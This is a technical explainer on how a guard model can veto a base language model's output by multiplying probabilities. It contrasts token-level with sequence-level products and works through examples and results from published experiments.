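# Token-level and sequence-level vetoes in controlled text generation

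## What does it mean for one model to veto another's output?

Controlled text generation means keeping a language model's output within limits that its training did not ensure, such as avoiding insults or producing only code that runs. Developers can retrain the model or intervene while it generates text. One way to intervene is to multiply the probabilities of the original model (the base model) by those of a second model (the guard). Anything very improbable under the guard then tends to become improbable in the combination too, which gives the guard a kind of veto.

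The arithmetic is simple. The harder matter is what exactly to multiply, because a language model does not produce its output in one piece.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prefix (the prompt and the tokens generated so far). The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, including one that marks the end of the text. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the next step begins. This is called autoregressive generation.

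The probability of a complete output follows from the chain rule of probability. As Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it, the output's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, the end marker included. For an output y of n tokens, with the prompt understood:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y₁ … yₙ)

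Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, then a full stop 0.8, then the end marker 0.5. The output "Paris." has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. Two hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of less than one in a billion. A low probability therefore counts as a veto only if it is low compared with the alternatives.

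Ordinary sampling cannot remove a token once it has been generated. Software around the model can discard a whole draft or run several in parallel, but this takes more computation. Within a single draft, each token becomes part of the prefix for every later token, so a veto may come too late to correct the draft.

### Multiplying probabilities

The multiplication rule owes its current name to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, who proposed combining several probabilistic models of the same data by multiplying the probabilities they assign to each item and then rescaling. With two models, the probability of an item d is

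p(d) = p₁(d) × p₂(d) / Z

where Z, the normaliser, is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over all possible items. Dividing by it makes the results add up to one.

Multiplying the experts' probabilities appealed to Hinton because each expert could be narrow. In a model of sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another subject-verb agreement, without either having to cover the other's rule. A sentence that breaks one of the rules has a low probability under the expert for that rule, which makes the product low too.

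*Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes a way to sample from the combined distribution. Each expert generates an item independently, and the items are discarded unless they are all the same. The items that survive follow the product distribution. This is impractical for text, because two models almost never produce the same paragraph, but it shows how a veto works. If one expert never generates a certain item, the experts can never agree on it. The paper also notes that an expert's score does not have to be a probability, as long as it is positive. A guard can therefore be a second language model or a classifier that scores text. If zeros are allowed, it can also be a program that returns 1 for code that compiles and 0 for code that does not.

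Statisticians had the formula well before 1999, as a way to merge several people's judgments. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed that work, and Hinton cites it for the idea of averaging opinions as log probabilities. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is why the method's older name is the logarithmic opinion pool. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) separates two versions. Geometric pooling raises each opinion to an exponent, with the exponents summing to one, and suits people who read the same evidence differently. Multiplicative pooling gives every opinion an exponent of one and suits people with separate evidence. If several experts each reach 0.9 independently, the group's probability should be above 0.9. A guard is probably closer to the second case, since it is added to supply information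 that the base model lacks or does not use, though two models trained on much the same text hardly have independent evidence.

An example with only three possible outputs, A, B and C, shows why multiplying two models' probabilities lets one model veto an output and averaging them does not. Suppose A is the output to block.

| Output | Base model | Guard | Average | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
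| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The raw products are 0, 0.15 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives the last column. Averaging still gives A a probability of 0.3. Giving the guard more weight in the average would make A rarer, but A disappears only when the base model's weight reaches zero, which leaves the guard as the only model determining the output. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) uses the term "0/1 forcing property" for the rule that a zero from any one model makes the combined probability zero. Logarithmic pools have this property, but linear averages have it only when one model has all the weight.

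Like the product, the minimum and the harmonic mean give zero to any item that one member gives zero. Chan and colleagues place all three rules in a family of generalised means and derive them from a common principle, minimising the average divergence from the members. With weights that sum to one, the product minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combination to each member. This divergence is infinite if the combination gives any probability to an item that a member rules out. Averaging minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises leaving out items that a member includes.

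### Hard and soft vetoes

A hard veto is a probability of exactly zero. When the two models' probabilities are multiplied, the product is zero no matter how high the base model's probability is. A soft veto is a small positive probability, so the output can still be generated if the base model's probability for it is high enough.

If the guard's column in the table is changed to 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, A drops from 0.60 to about 0.06, which looks like a working veto. But if the base model instead gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each, A still ends up at two thirds, because the base model's odds for A over B are 98 to 1 and the guard's odds for B over A are only 24.5 to 1. This kind of veto is therefore weakest when the base model assigns the highest probability to the output the guard is meant to block.

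Weights can change how much influence the guard has. A weight of 2 squares the guard's probabilities and therefore its odds against A, which lowers A's probability in the last example from two thirds to under 8 percent. Hinton (2002) likened an expert with a weight of 100 to a hundred copies of the same expert. But the weight magnifies all of the guard's preferences, including those among harmless outputs, so a heavily weighted guard also changes text that needed no correction. A weight has no effect on a hard veto unless it is zero, which switches the guard off.

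*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combined a hard veto with a soft one. It steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, away from toxic language with two models of the same size or smaller: an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step, the system first kept only the base model's most likely tokens, which together held 90 percent of the probability, and set all others to zero. This was the hard veto, and its purpose was fluency. The soft veto, against toxicity, then multiplied each remaining token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, with that ratio raised to the power α. Liu and colleagues set α to 2.0 after examining the trade-off between detoxification and fluency.

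Steering GPT-2 with an expert and an anti-expert reduced toxic output but did not eliminate it, which is about what can be expected of a soft veto. An automatic classifier flagged at least one of 25 attempts as toxic for 52 percent of the prompts without steering, and for about 13 percent with the largest expert and anti-expert.

If every possible output gets a zero from at least one member, the normaliser is zero and no combined distribution exists. Dietrich and List avoid this by admitting only opinions that give every possibility a nonzero probability. Allard and colleagues call the situation a deadlock and suggest, in practice, keeping all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. This prevents the deadlock but turns every hard veto into a soft one. Language models have a similar floor, because the function that turns their raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above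 zero. A hard veto in text generation therefore has to come from an explicit rule, such as a cut-off or a checker that returns zero.

### Two places to multiply

Hinton's formula leaves open what an "item" is. A footnote in both of his papers settles it for sequences: the item is the whole sequence. For text, that means multiplying the probabilities of complete outputs and rescaling once:

sequence-level product: p(y) × g(y) / Z

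Here g is the guard, and Z sums over every complete output. But language models also supply probabilities at every step, so the same multiplication can apply to the next token t after a prefix s, with a fresh rescaling each time:

token-level product: p(t | s) × g(t | s) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) sums only over the vocabulary. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call these the global and the local product of experts. The two products are in general different distributions. Most systems multiply token by token because summing the probabilities of infinitely many possible texts is infeasible.

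### Harms that no single token contains

Some harms come from a single word, such as a slur. A filter that checks one token at a time, or at most a short phrase, can catch them. Other harms depend on the whole text, and they differ in how early someone reading the prefix could notice them.

When a model reproduces a protected text, such as several pages of a novel, no particular token marks the point where quotation turns into copying. Each word is harmless on its own, and so is nearly every sentence. A run of five words that matches the book may be chance, and a run of thirty may be a legitimate quotation, but three pages are a copy. The harm gradually becomes visible to a reader who has the book at hand.

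A defect in a program can take longer to appear. Suppose one line of a small web service reads a file name from the visitor's request, the next joins that name to the path of a public folder, and a third opens the file and sends back its contents. Each of these lines appears in thousands of sound programs, but together they let a visitor enter a name that leads outside the public folder and retrieves private files. After two lines the program is not yet flawed, because it could still check that the path stays inside the folder. It becomes flawed when the third line arrives without that check, which may be in the last few tokens. Tools for checking code also differ in when they can give a verdict. According to Loula and colleagues, a type-checker or a linter (a program that looks for suspicious constructions without running the code) can check partial code with little computation, while running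 the code on a test case takes more and gives a verdict less often.

The danger in a set of instructions can become visible early or late in the text, depending on whether the reader knows their purpose. A cleaning guide may recommend a bleach-based product in its second step and an acidic descaler in its sixth, with no rinsing in between, and the two together give off chlorine gas. A reader who doesn't know the guide's purpose sees the danger only when the descaler appears. If the prompt asked for a way to make a toxic gas at home, a reader who has seen that prompt can recognize the danger from the opening words, before the text names any product.

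### The myopic filter

The guard that needs the least compute checks each token or prefix as it stands and blocks it if it looks bad. This filter is myopic because it doesn't estimate how the text will continue. Loula and colleagues also use "myopic" for samplers that look only one token ahead and so follow paths that end in poor complete texts.

A myopic filter conflates the question of whether a prefix is acceptable with the question of where it leads. Under a programming language's formal grammar, the fragment `print("hello` is not a valid program, because the quotation mark and the bracket are still open, but it can become one. A checker that required a valid program after every token would reject nearly all code almost immediately, so checkers for unfinished code test whether some valid completion exists. That test is too lenient for harm, since a harmless completion almost always exists.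 The relevant quantity is the probability that the base model will write a harmless completion, known as the value of the prefix.

Confusing the questions can lead a filter to pass openings that usually turn out badly and block openings that could turn out well. The first two lines of the web service are acceptable, so a myopic filter passes them even if the base model would leave out the check nine times in ten. Conversely, a safety leaflet might begin "Pour bleach onto an acidic descaler and" and continue "you will breathe in chlorine gas, so keep them apart". The opening alone reads like a dangerous instruction, and a filter that blocks it also blocks the warning. With a hard veto, this mistake can't be corrected later. Loula and colleagues require every extension of a zero-scoring prefix to score zero too, so giving an opening a zero rules out every text that starts with it, including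 the good ones.

Token-level guards differ in how well they anticipate later text. Liu and colleagues illustrate their system with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his". Neither word is toxic, but the difference reflects how such sentences tend to continue in toxic comments. The next-token probabilities of a guard that is itself a language model therefore contain some information about what may follow. However, they reflect how the guard would continue the text, and the base model will write the rest. By the time the harm is detectable, the sampler may already have reached a dead end, a prefix from which every continuation is blocked.

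## Why does multiplying token by token differ from multiplying whole outputs?

Multiplying two models token by token involves the same factors as multiplying them over whole outputs, but the results differ because the rescaling differs. The token-level product has a normaliser at every step, whose size depends on the prefix, while the sequence-level product has a single normaliser that is the same for every output.

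### The relation between the two products

Let T(y) be the probability of a complete output y under the token-level product, and S(y) its probability under the sequence-level product. Generating y takes m steps, counting the end marker, and Z₁ to Zₘ are the normalisers at those steps. Multiplying the steps together gives

T(y) = p(y) × g(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ)

The sequence-level product has the same numerator and a single normaliser:

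S(y) = p(y) × g(y) / Z

Dividing S(y) by T(y) and rearranging gives

S(y) = T(y) × (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₘ) / Z

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) states this identity in an appendix. The paper's method predicts how a language model would behave after reinforcement learning on a new goal, without running that training, by multiplying versions of the model already trained on other goals. Hamidieh and colleagues generate text with the token-level product, treat it as an approximation, and measured its error on a small model. The identity holds for any exponents, provided both products use the same ones. In PoEM, the original model's exponent is one minus the sum of the others, so it can be negative.

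Z is the same for every output, so only the per-step normalisers can change the outputs' relative probabilities. Since the S(y) add up to one, Z must equal the average of Z₁ × … × Zₘ over outputs drawn from the token-level product. An output is therefore more probable under the sequence-level product than under the token-level product exactly when its normalisers multiply to more than that average. If the normalisers multiply to the same number for every output, the two products assign the same probabilities.

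### A two-step example

Suppose each output has two tokens. The first is *a* or *b*, and the base model and the guard each give both options probability 0.5. After *b*, both models give a safe ending probability 1. After *a*, the base model gives a harmful ending probability 0.99 and a safe ending 0.01, and the guard reverses these probabilities.

| Complete output | Base model | Guard | Token-level product | Sequence-level product |
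|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, harmful ending | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.0097 |
| a, safe ending | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.0097 |
| b, safe ending | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.981 |

In the token-level column, the first step multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 for each token and rescales, which leaves a and b at 0.5 each. After a, both endings have a raw product of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0198, rescales it to 0.5. The harmful output has probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent.

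In the sequence-level column, the raw products of the three complete outputs are 0.002475, 0.002475 and 0.25, which sum to 0.25495. The harmful output's probability is therefore 0.002475 / 0.25495, or just under 1 percent. The identity gives the same answer: the normalisers on the harmful path are 0.5 and 0.0198, and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.0198 / 0.25495 is 0.0097.

With exponents of one half, the token-level figure stays at 25 percent because the two models' odds after a still cancel. The sequence-level figure rises to 8.3 percent because taking square roots reduces the advantage of the b output over the harmful one from about 100:1 to about 10:1.

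The gap arises only because the models disagree by different amounts after a and after b. If they disagreed after b exactly as they do after a, every path would have the normalisers 0.5 and 0.0198, and both products would give harmful outputs half of the time.

### What the rescaling erases

With exponents of one, the normaliser at a prefix is the probability that the two models, each drawing a token independently, draw the same one. The draws always match after b, but match about one time in fifty after a, where each model gives almost no probability to the other's preferred ending.

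The token-level product divides by this number once and then drops it. Both endings after *a* had raw products below 0.01, but after rescaling both are 0.5, the same as if the two models had been evenly split between them. Later steps can't lower the probability of *a*, because the sampler has already chosen it. Loula and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the per-step normalisers back in, which penalises drafts that passed through prefixes where every continuation scored poorly.

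Earlier work on labelling and translating sentences describes a related problem called label bias. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, illustrate it with a search program that keeps the two best unfinished sentences at each step. One of the two is bad, but the scores of its continuations must sum to one, as the good sentence's do, so they score about as high and take up places in the next step. Without that constraint, training could give every continuation of the bad sentence a low score, and the search would drop it.

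Goyal and colleagues point out that a model that conditions on the whole input and on everything written so far can represent any distribution over outputs, whether or not its scores sum to one at each step. Generating text one token at a time can therefore reproduce the sequence-level product exactly, given the right next-token probabilities. Multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities and rescaling does not usually produce those probabilities.

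The same experiments show how to make the per-step normalisers harmless within a single network. In an ordinary translation model of the time, search with rescaled scores reached 27.62 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, while search with raw scores reached only 4.30. Goyal and colleagues then trained a version with a penalty that pushed the logarithm of each normaliser towards zero, and so the normaliser itself towards one, where rescaling changes little. The average logarithm fell from 24.7 to 0.65 on the training data, and the BLEU score fell by about one point.

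Two finished models do not have this freedom. In an ordinary network, the size of the raw scores is mostly an arbitrary result of training, so little is lost by dividing it out. In a product of two models, each factor is already a proper probability, so dividing by the normaliser discards information about how much the two distributions overlap.

### A safe guard does not make the product safe

In the example, the guard alone is harmful 0.5 percent of the time and the token-level product 25 percent of the time. This gap can grow without any change to the guard. If the base model's probability of the harmful ending after a rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its odds for that ending become 9,999 to 1. The guard's odds against it are still 99 to 1, so the combined odds are 101 to 1 in favour of harm. The token-level product still begins with the token a 50 percent of the time, so it is harmful 49.5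 percent of the time, almost as often as the base model without any guard. The sequence-level figure rises only from 0.97 to 0.99 percent.

Making the guard stricter doesn't remove the problem if its veto is still soft, because the token-level figure approaches 50 percent again when the base model is confident enough. So a developer who finds that the guard alone very rarely produces harmful output has learned very little about how often the token-level product will.

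Multiplying token by token can often produce harmful outputs even when each model alone rarely does. Suppose the base model starts with the token *a* 1 percent of the time and then ends harmfully with probability 0.99, while the guard starts with *a* 99 percent of the time and then ends harmfully with probability 0.01. If the first token is *b* instead, both models end safely. Each model alone is therefore harmful about 1 percent of the time. In the token-level product, *a* and *b* are equally likely as first tokens, because 0.01 × 0.99 equals 0.99 × 0.01. After *a*, harmful and safe endings are equally likely for the same reason, so the product is harmful 25 percent of the time.

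This could happen with real text. A guard trained on safety advice might often begin a passage about mixing cleaning products, because its passages end in a warning. The base model might rarely write about the subject but usually give the recipe when it does. Multiplying token by token combines the guard's high probability of starting the passage with the base model's high probability of finishing it with the recipe. The sequence-level product keeps the harmful output at about 1 percent here, because neither model gives that complete text much probability.

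### Hard vetoes survive, at the price of dead ends

Multiplying token by token still means the sampler can never write a complete output to which the guard gives a probability of exactly zero. By the chain rule, the guard's next-token probabilities for that output multiply to zero, so at least one of them must be zero. The token-level product is also zero at that step, so the sampler cannot choose the token that the output requires.

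The token-level veto excludes only texts that the sequence-level product also excludes. When the guard gives a token zero probability after some prefix, every complete text that begins with that prefix and token has zero probability under the guard, so the sequence-level product is zero for all of them too. Chan and colleagues prove that, for the whole family of generalised means, a zero for a prefix implies a zero for every text that starts with it. This can fail for other ways of combining models. For example, a rule that scores text by the squared difference between two models' probabilities gives zero to any prefix that has the same probability under both, even if the probabilities of its continuations differ.

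Both arguments assume that the guard's next-token probabilities multiply to its probability for the whole text, as a language model's do. A checker that reads only finished outputs has no next-token probabilities, so its zero cannot take effect until the output is finished. An ordinary language model never gives an exact zero, so the result applies to guards with explicit cut-offs or rules.

Multiplying token by token can fail when a zero comes late in the output. Suppose that after a, the base model gives the harmful ending probability 1 and the guard gives it 0. The base model then gives the safe ending probability 0, so both raw products are zero and there is nothing to rescale. The token-level sampler reaches this dead end half of the time. Multiplying whole outputs avoids it by giving probability 1 to b with its safe ending, the only complete output that both models allow.

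A program that hits a dead end can throw the draft away and start again. In this example that gives the right answer, because only b remains. In general, restarting removes the stuck drafts but doesn't restore the missing normalisers, so the finished drafts keep the proportions of the token-level product. In a long text, restarting may also waste hundreds of tokens, since the zero can come well after the choice that made it unavoidable.

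The practical remedy in the literature on pooling opinions is to keep every probability between 0.001 and 0.999. This removes the dead end here, but it makes the token-level product harmful 25 percent of the time. After token a, the base model gives the harmful ending a probability of 0.999 and the safe ending 0.001, while the guard gives them 0.001 and 0.999. The products are equal, so the two endings are equally likely.

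Developers sometimes mask a forbidden token instead, setting its probability to zero in every model and rescaling each model before multiplying. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026), a paper on combining several trained models, warns that the product of the masked models generally differs from the original sequence-level product restricted to texts without that token. In the first version of the example, masking the harmful ending makes both models end safely after *a* with probability 1, so even their sequence-level product chooses *a* half of the time. If the harmful output were instead removed from the original sequence-level product and the rest rescaled, the product would choose *a* about 1 percent of the time. Neither method emits the forbidden token, but half of the texts produced with masking are ones that the base model would almost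 never have written. If the mask has missed some variant of the harm, that variant is likely to appear after prefixes like *a*.

### The factor that the token-level product leaves out

The next-token rule that would reproduce the sequence-level product follows from its definition. To find the probability of token t after prefix s, add up p(y) × g(y) for every complete output y that begins with s and then t. Each model's probability for such an output splits into three parts: the prefix, the token, and the remainder r. The prefix part is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is

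S(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) × g(t | s) × F(s, t)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and

F(s, t) = sum over all remainders r of p(r | s, t) × g(r | s, t)

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* derives this rule and identifies F as the part that the local rule omits. With exponents of one, F is the probability that the two models, continuing independently from the same point, write exactly the same remaining text. Hinton's procedure of keeping only unanimous results applies the same idea to a whole text.

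In the two-step example, F is 0.0198 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The weights for the first token are therefore 0.25 × 0.0198 and 0.25 × 1, which gives *a* a probability of about 1.9 percent instead of 50 percent. After *a*, both products give the two endings equal probability, so the sequence-level product reaches the harmful ending less often only because it rarely starts with *a*.

This also explains why it hardly changes when the base model's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. The harmful ending is then almost certain after *a*, but F after *a* drops to about 0.0101, so the sampler starts with *a* only half as often, which nearly cancels the increase.

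In principle, F can be calculated backwards from finished texts, where it is 1. For any earlier prefix, F is a sum over every possible next token, where each term is the product of the two models' probabilities for that token and the value of F after it. At the start of the text, this sum is Z. The calculation takes a few lines for two tokens, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of only ten tokens.

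Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were probable under both. Compared with the product of the complete probabilities, the token-level product put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely opening under either prompt, so it scores well at the first step, although the completions that begin with it are not especially likely under either. "Carl" is a less likely opening, but "Sagan" is presumably a likely next word under both prompts.

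As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the completions under a single prompt that asked for a favorite "physicist and author". The correlation with those single-prompt scores was 0.958 for the sequence-level scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores. The demonstration illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show how often the mechanism matters, because it used one pair of prompts, an old model, and 200 completions found by a search that itself relied on token-level scores.

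### Agreement and predictability

When the exponents are one, F is an imperfect measure of agreement. Two models with identical probabilities may still rarely write the same text, because many different texts can be good.

Suppose that b can be followed by 100 safe endings instead of one, and that both models give each ending a probability of 0.01. Their distributions over these endings are identical, but independent samples from the two models match only 1 time in 100, so F after b falls from 1 to 0.01, below the 0.0198 after a. The sequence-level product now starts with a about two thirds of the time and is harmful 33 percent of the time, while the token-level product's rate stays at 25 percent. In the original example, the sequence-level rate was only 1 percent because b had a single, fully predictable ending.

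Exponents that sum to one remove this effect. With an exponent of one half for each model, each of the 100 endings contributes the square root of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01. These add up to 1, so F after b is 1 again and the sequence-level product returns to 8.3 percent. By Hölder's inequality, the normaliser cannot exceed one when the exponents sum to one, and it equals one only where the models with nonzero exponents have the same probabilities. A low normaliser is then evidence only of disagreement between the models.

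An exponent of one half gives the guard a weaker veto than an exponent of one, which is why the original example gives 8.3 percent instead of 1 percent. But with exponents of one, the sequence-level product favours text that is predictable under both models, and that text isn't always safer. Safe text usually has many possible wordings. A refusal has dozens of natural forms and a harmless story has countless ones, whereas a passage copied from a book has exactly one.

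### The same conflict in the pooling of opinions

Statisticians encountered the underlying problem in their work on opinion pools. Computing a next-token probability from a distribution over complete texts takes two operations. Marginalisation adds up the probabilities of all the texts that share a beginning. Conditioning keeps only the texts that fit the prefix already written and rescales their probabilities. For each operation, the question is whether pooling before it gives the same result as pooling after it.

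In a logarithmic pool, the older name for a product of experts, conditioning before or after multiplying gives the same result, but marginalising before or after multiplying can give different results. In the two-step example, both endings after *a* have probability 0.5 whether one restricts each model to texts that start with *a* and then multiplies, or multiplies complete texts and then restricts the result. The probability of *a* itself depends on the order. Summing over endings first gives 0.5 in each model, and the product is also 0.5 after rescaling, while multiplying complete texts first and then summing gives 0.019. The token-level product sums first at every step, because a next-token probability is already a sum over all possible futures.

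More generally, when the exponents of a logarithmic pool sum to one, experts who all receive the same new evidence can each update their opinion and then pool, or pool first and update the joint opinion, and get the same result. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a rule with this property "externally Bayesian". Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, had already connected the property to this form of the logarithmic pool. If the exponents sum to two, the pool counts the shared evidence twice.

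Conditioning on a prefix does not require the exponents to sum to one. Each text either begins with the prefix or does not, so the evidence is 1 or 0, and squaring it changes nothing. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states that restricting the possibilities to a subset commutes with logarithmic pooling for any exponents, and that the exponents must sum to one only when the evidence is graded. The account of the two-step example therefore holds for exponents of one as well as one half.

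Unlike multiplication, weighted averaging commutes with marginalisation but not with conditioning. With three or more possible items, it is the only kind of rule that commutes with marginalisation. To see why it fails to commute with conditioning, suppose one model opens with the token *a* 90 percent of the time and always continues with *x*, and another opens with *a* 10 percent of the time and always continues with *y*. If we average their probabilities for complete texts with equal weights, 90 percent of the texts that start with *a* continue with *x*. If we average their next-token probabilities after *a* the same way, *x* gets only 50 percent.

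Averaging token by token is easy to correct, though. After "a", the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1, in proportion to the probability each model assigned to the text so far, which the sampler already has. The sampler could also pick one of the two models at random and use it to generate the whole text. Multiplying token by token is much harder to correct because the correction requires information about text that hasn't been generated yet.

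No pooling formula is consistent under both operations, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which takes the result from O'Hagan and colleagues. The same paper reports an objection from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek that a pooled distribution need not behave like a personal belief, because nobody holds it. This objection is reasonable for a committee that publishes a single forecast, but a text generator has to choose its first token before the rest of the text exists, so the order of operations determines how often harm occurs.

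Another argument is that a good rule should not commute with marginalisation at all. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors for the probability of each combination of residence and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor's figures make the extraterrestrial likely, the man has reason to ignore that professor's opinion about the residence. A rule that commutes with marginalisation ignores this evidence, because it gives the same answer as if he had asked only about the residence. Similarly, the models' probabilities for the endings after the token a are evidence about whether to begin with a, but the token-level product chooses the first token without using them.

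## How much does the difference matter in practice?

In the two-step example, which used invented probabilities, the token-level product gave harmful outputs 25 percent of the time and the sequence-level product about 1 percent. Experiments on real language models give mixed results. In some, the choice of product changes which outputs rank highest. In others, switching to the sequence-level product has almost no measured effect or makes the text worse.

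### What a comparison has to measure

The identity between the two products shows when the difference should matter. Let w(y) be Z₁ × … × Zₘ / Z, the factor that turns an output's token-level probability into its sequence-level probability. Over outputs drawn from the token-level product, w averages one. Let h(y) be any property of an output, such as a style score, or a 1 for harmful texts and a 0 for the rest. Then

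average of h under S − average of h under T = covariance of w and h under T

In the two-step example, w is about 0.04 for both outputs that begin with *a* and 1.96 for the one that begins with *b*. Every harmful output begins with *a*, so w and harm are strongly related, and the rate of harm falls by 24 percentage points. If harmful endings had been equally common after *a* and *b*, the same large differences in w would not have changed the rate of harm.

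The two products can therefore differ greatly as distributions and still agree on a particular property. An experiment has to measure both how much w varies and whether it correlates with that property.

### Toxicity in twenty tokens

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer GPT-2 token by token on 10,000 nontoxic prompts. This cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52 to about 13 percent.

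Each continuation had at most 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words. That is enough for an insult or a slur, but not for three copied pages, a web service with a missing check, or a cleaning guide whose second and sixth steps are dangerous together. A test this short can only detect harms that are recognizable within a few words, which are the ones a token-level veto handles best.

The experiment also didn't test a sequence-level version. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with unsteered GPT-2 and other steering methods, so their results show that the token-level product reduces toxicity, but not how much further the sequence-level product would have reduced it. The two products could differ wherever every likely continuation of a prefix is toxic, but a 20-token output contains few such prefixes and little text after them that could become toxic.

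### Why "a great guy" beats "Carl Sagan"

Chan and colleagues compared the two products directly in their GPT-2 test with the physicist and author prompts. The correlation with scores under the joint prompt was 0.958 for sequence-level scores and 0.090 for token-level scores, and the latter is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A bland phrase can win, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under both prompts the first word is "a" with probability 0.10, followed by one of 20 equally likely phrases, including "great guy". The first word is "Carl" with probability 0.01, and "Sagan" always follows it. Under either prompt alone, "Carl Sagan" has probability 0.01 and "a great guy" has probability 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. The sequence-level product squares these probabilities, which makes "Carl Sagan" four times as likely as "a great guy".

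The token-level product squares the first-word probabilities, so "a" leads "Carl" by 100 to 1. After "a", each of the 20 phrases has a squared probability of 0.0025, but rescaling raises it back to 0.05. As a result, "a great guy" leads "Carl" by 5 to 1. Squaring should penalize the uncertain ending as well as the unlikely first word, but rescaling cancels the penalty on the ending and leaves only the one on the first word.

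In this illustration the two prompts agree perfectly, and the whole gap comes from using an exponent of one for each. With exponents of one half, both products would give "Carl Sagan" odds of 2 to 1. The real prompts do disagree, since "James Baldwin" is a likely completion for the author and an unlikely one for the physicist. But Chan and colleagues also used exponents of one in this test, so an unknown part of the measured gap reflects how predictable a completion is rather than whether both prompts support it.

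The search also kept completions with high token-level scores, so those scores covered a narrower range than they would in an unselected sample, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The sequence-level figure is helped by comparing GPT-2's probabilities for a text with its probabilities for the same text under a similar prompt. The test is good evidence that the two products can rank ordinary sentences very differently, but the contrast between 0.958 and 0.090 probably exaggerates how differently they behave in general.

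### Does the correction improve answers?

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also tested larger models on tasks whose answers a program can check. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They gave each model two different prompts for the same task and combined the two distributions. For the product, they raised each distribution to the power of one half. They approximated the sequence-level result with sequential Monte Carlo, which here ran ten weighted drafts side by side. Each task had 100 examples, and every run was repeated with five random seeds.

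The score is the share of probability that the combined distribution puts on correct answers. For Llama the results, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Better single prompt | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Producing JSON, a structured data format | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
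| Grade-school mathematics | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

Across the three models and five tasks, the product scored higher than averaging in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. The minimum, which gives each output the lower of its two probabilities before rescaling, scored higher than averaging in all 15. The product was clearly ahead of the better of the two single prompts in only 8 cases, none of which involved multiple-choice questions.

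An equal average of two distributions over complete answers has an accuracy equal to the mean of theirs, so it can't be more accurate than the better of the two, but their product can. On grade-school mathematics, Phi scored 15.4 percent with one prompt and 5.3 percent with the other, and the product scored 33.1 percent. This is probably because answers can be wrong in many different ways, so the probability that both prompts share falls more often on the right answer.

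The table does not show that the sequence-level product beats the token-level one, because every combined figure in it comes from the same ten-draft sampler. Compared with plain token-level multiplication, the gains are small. For Phi on word sorting, moving from the token-level product to ten weighted drafts raised accuracy from 26.2 to 28.5 percent, with margins of error of 1.6 and 1.1 points. With the minimum instead of the product, accuracy rose from 26.6 to 29.0 percent, with a margin of 3.6 points on the first figure. In a separate set of runs by Chan and colleagues on the same models, using weighted drafts for the product raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Qwen on database queries and lowered it by 2.3 points for Llama on word sorting, both within the margins of error.

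Chan and colleagues also asked whether a closer approximation goes with higher accuracy. They measured closeness by the logarithm of the sampler's estimate of Z, which tends to rise as the drafts come closer to the sequence-level distribution. This measure mostly had a significant positive correlation with accuracy for the product and the minimum, but the correlations for averaging and the maximum were weak and mostly negative. Averaging is a useful check because the accuracy of a perfect sequence-level average depends only on its members, so a better sampler cannot raise it.

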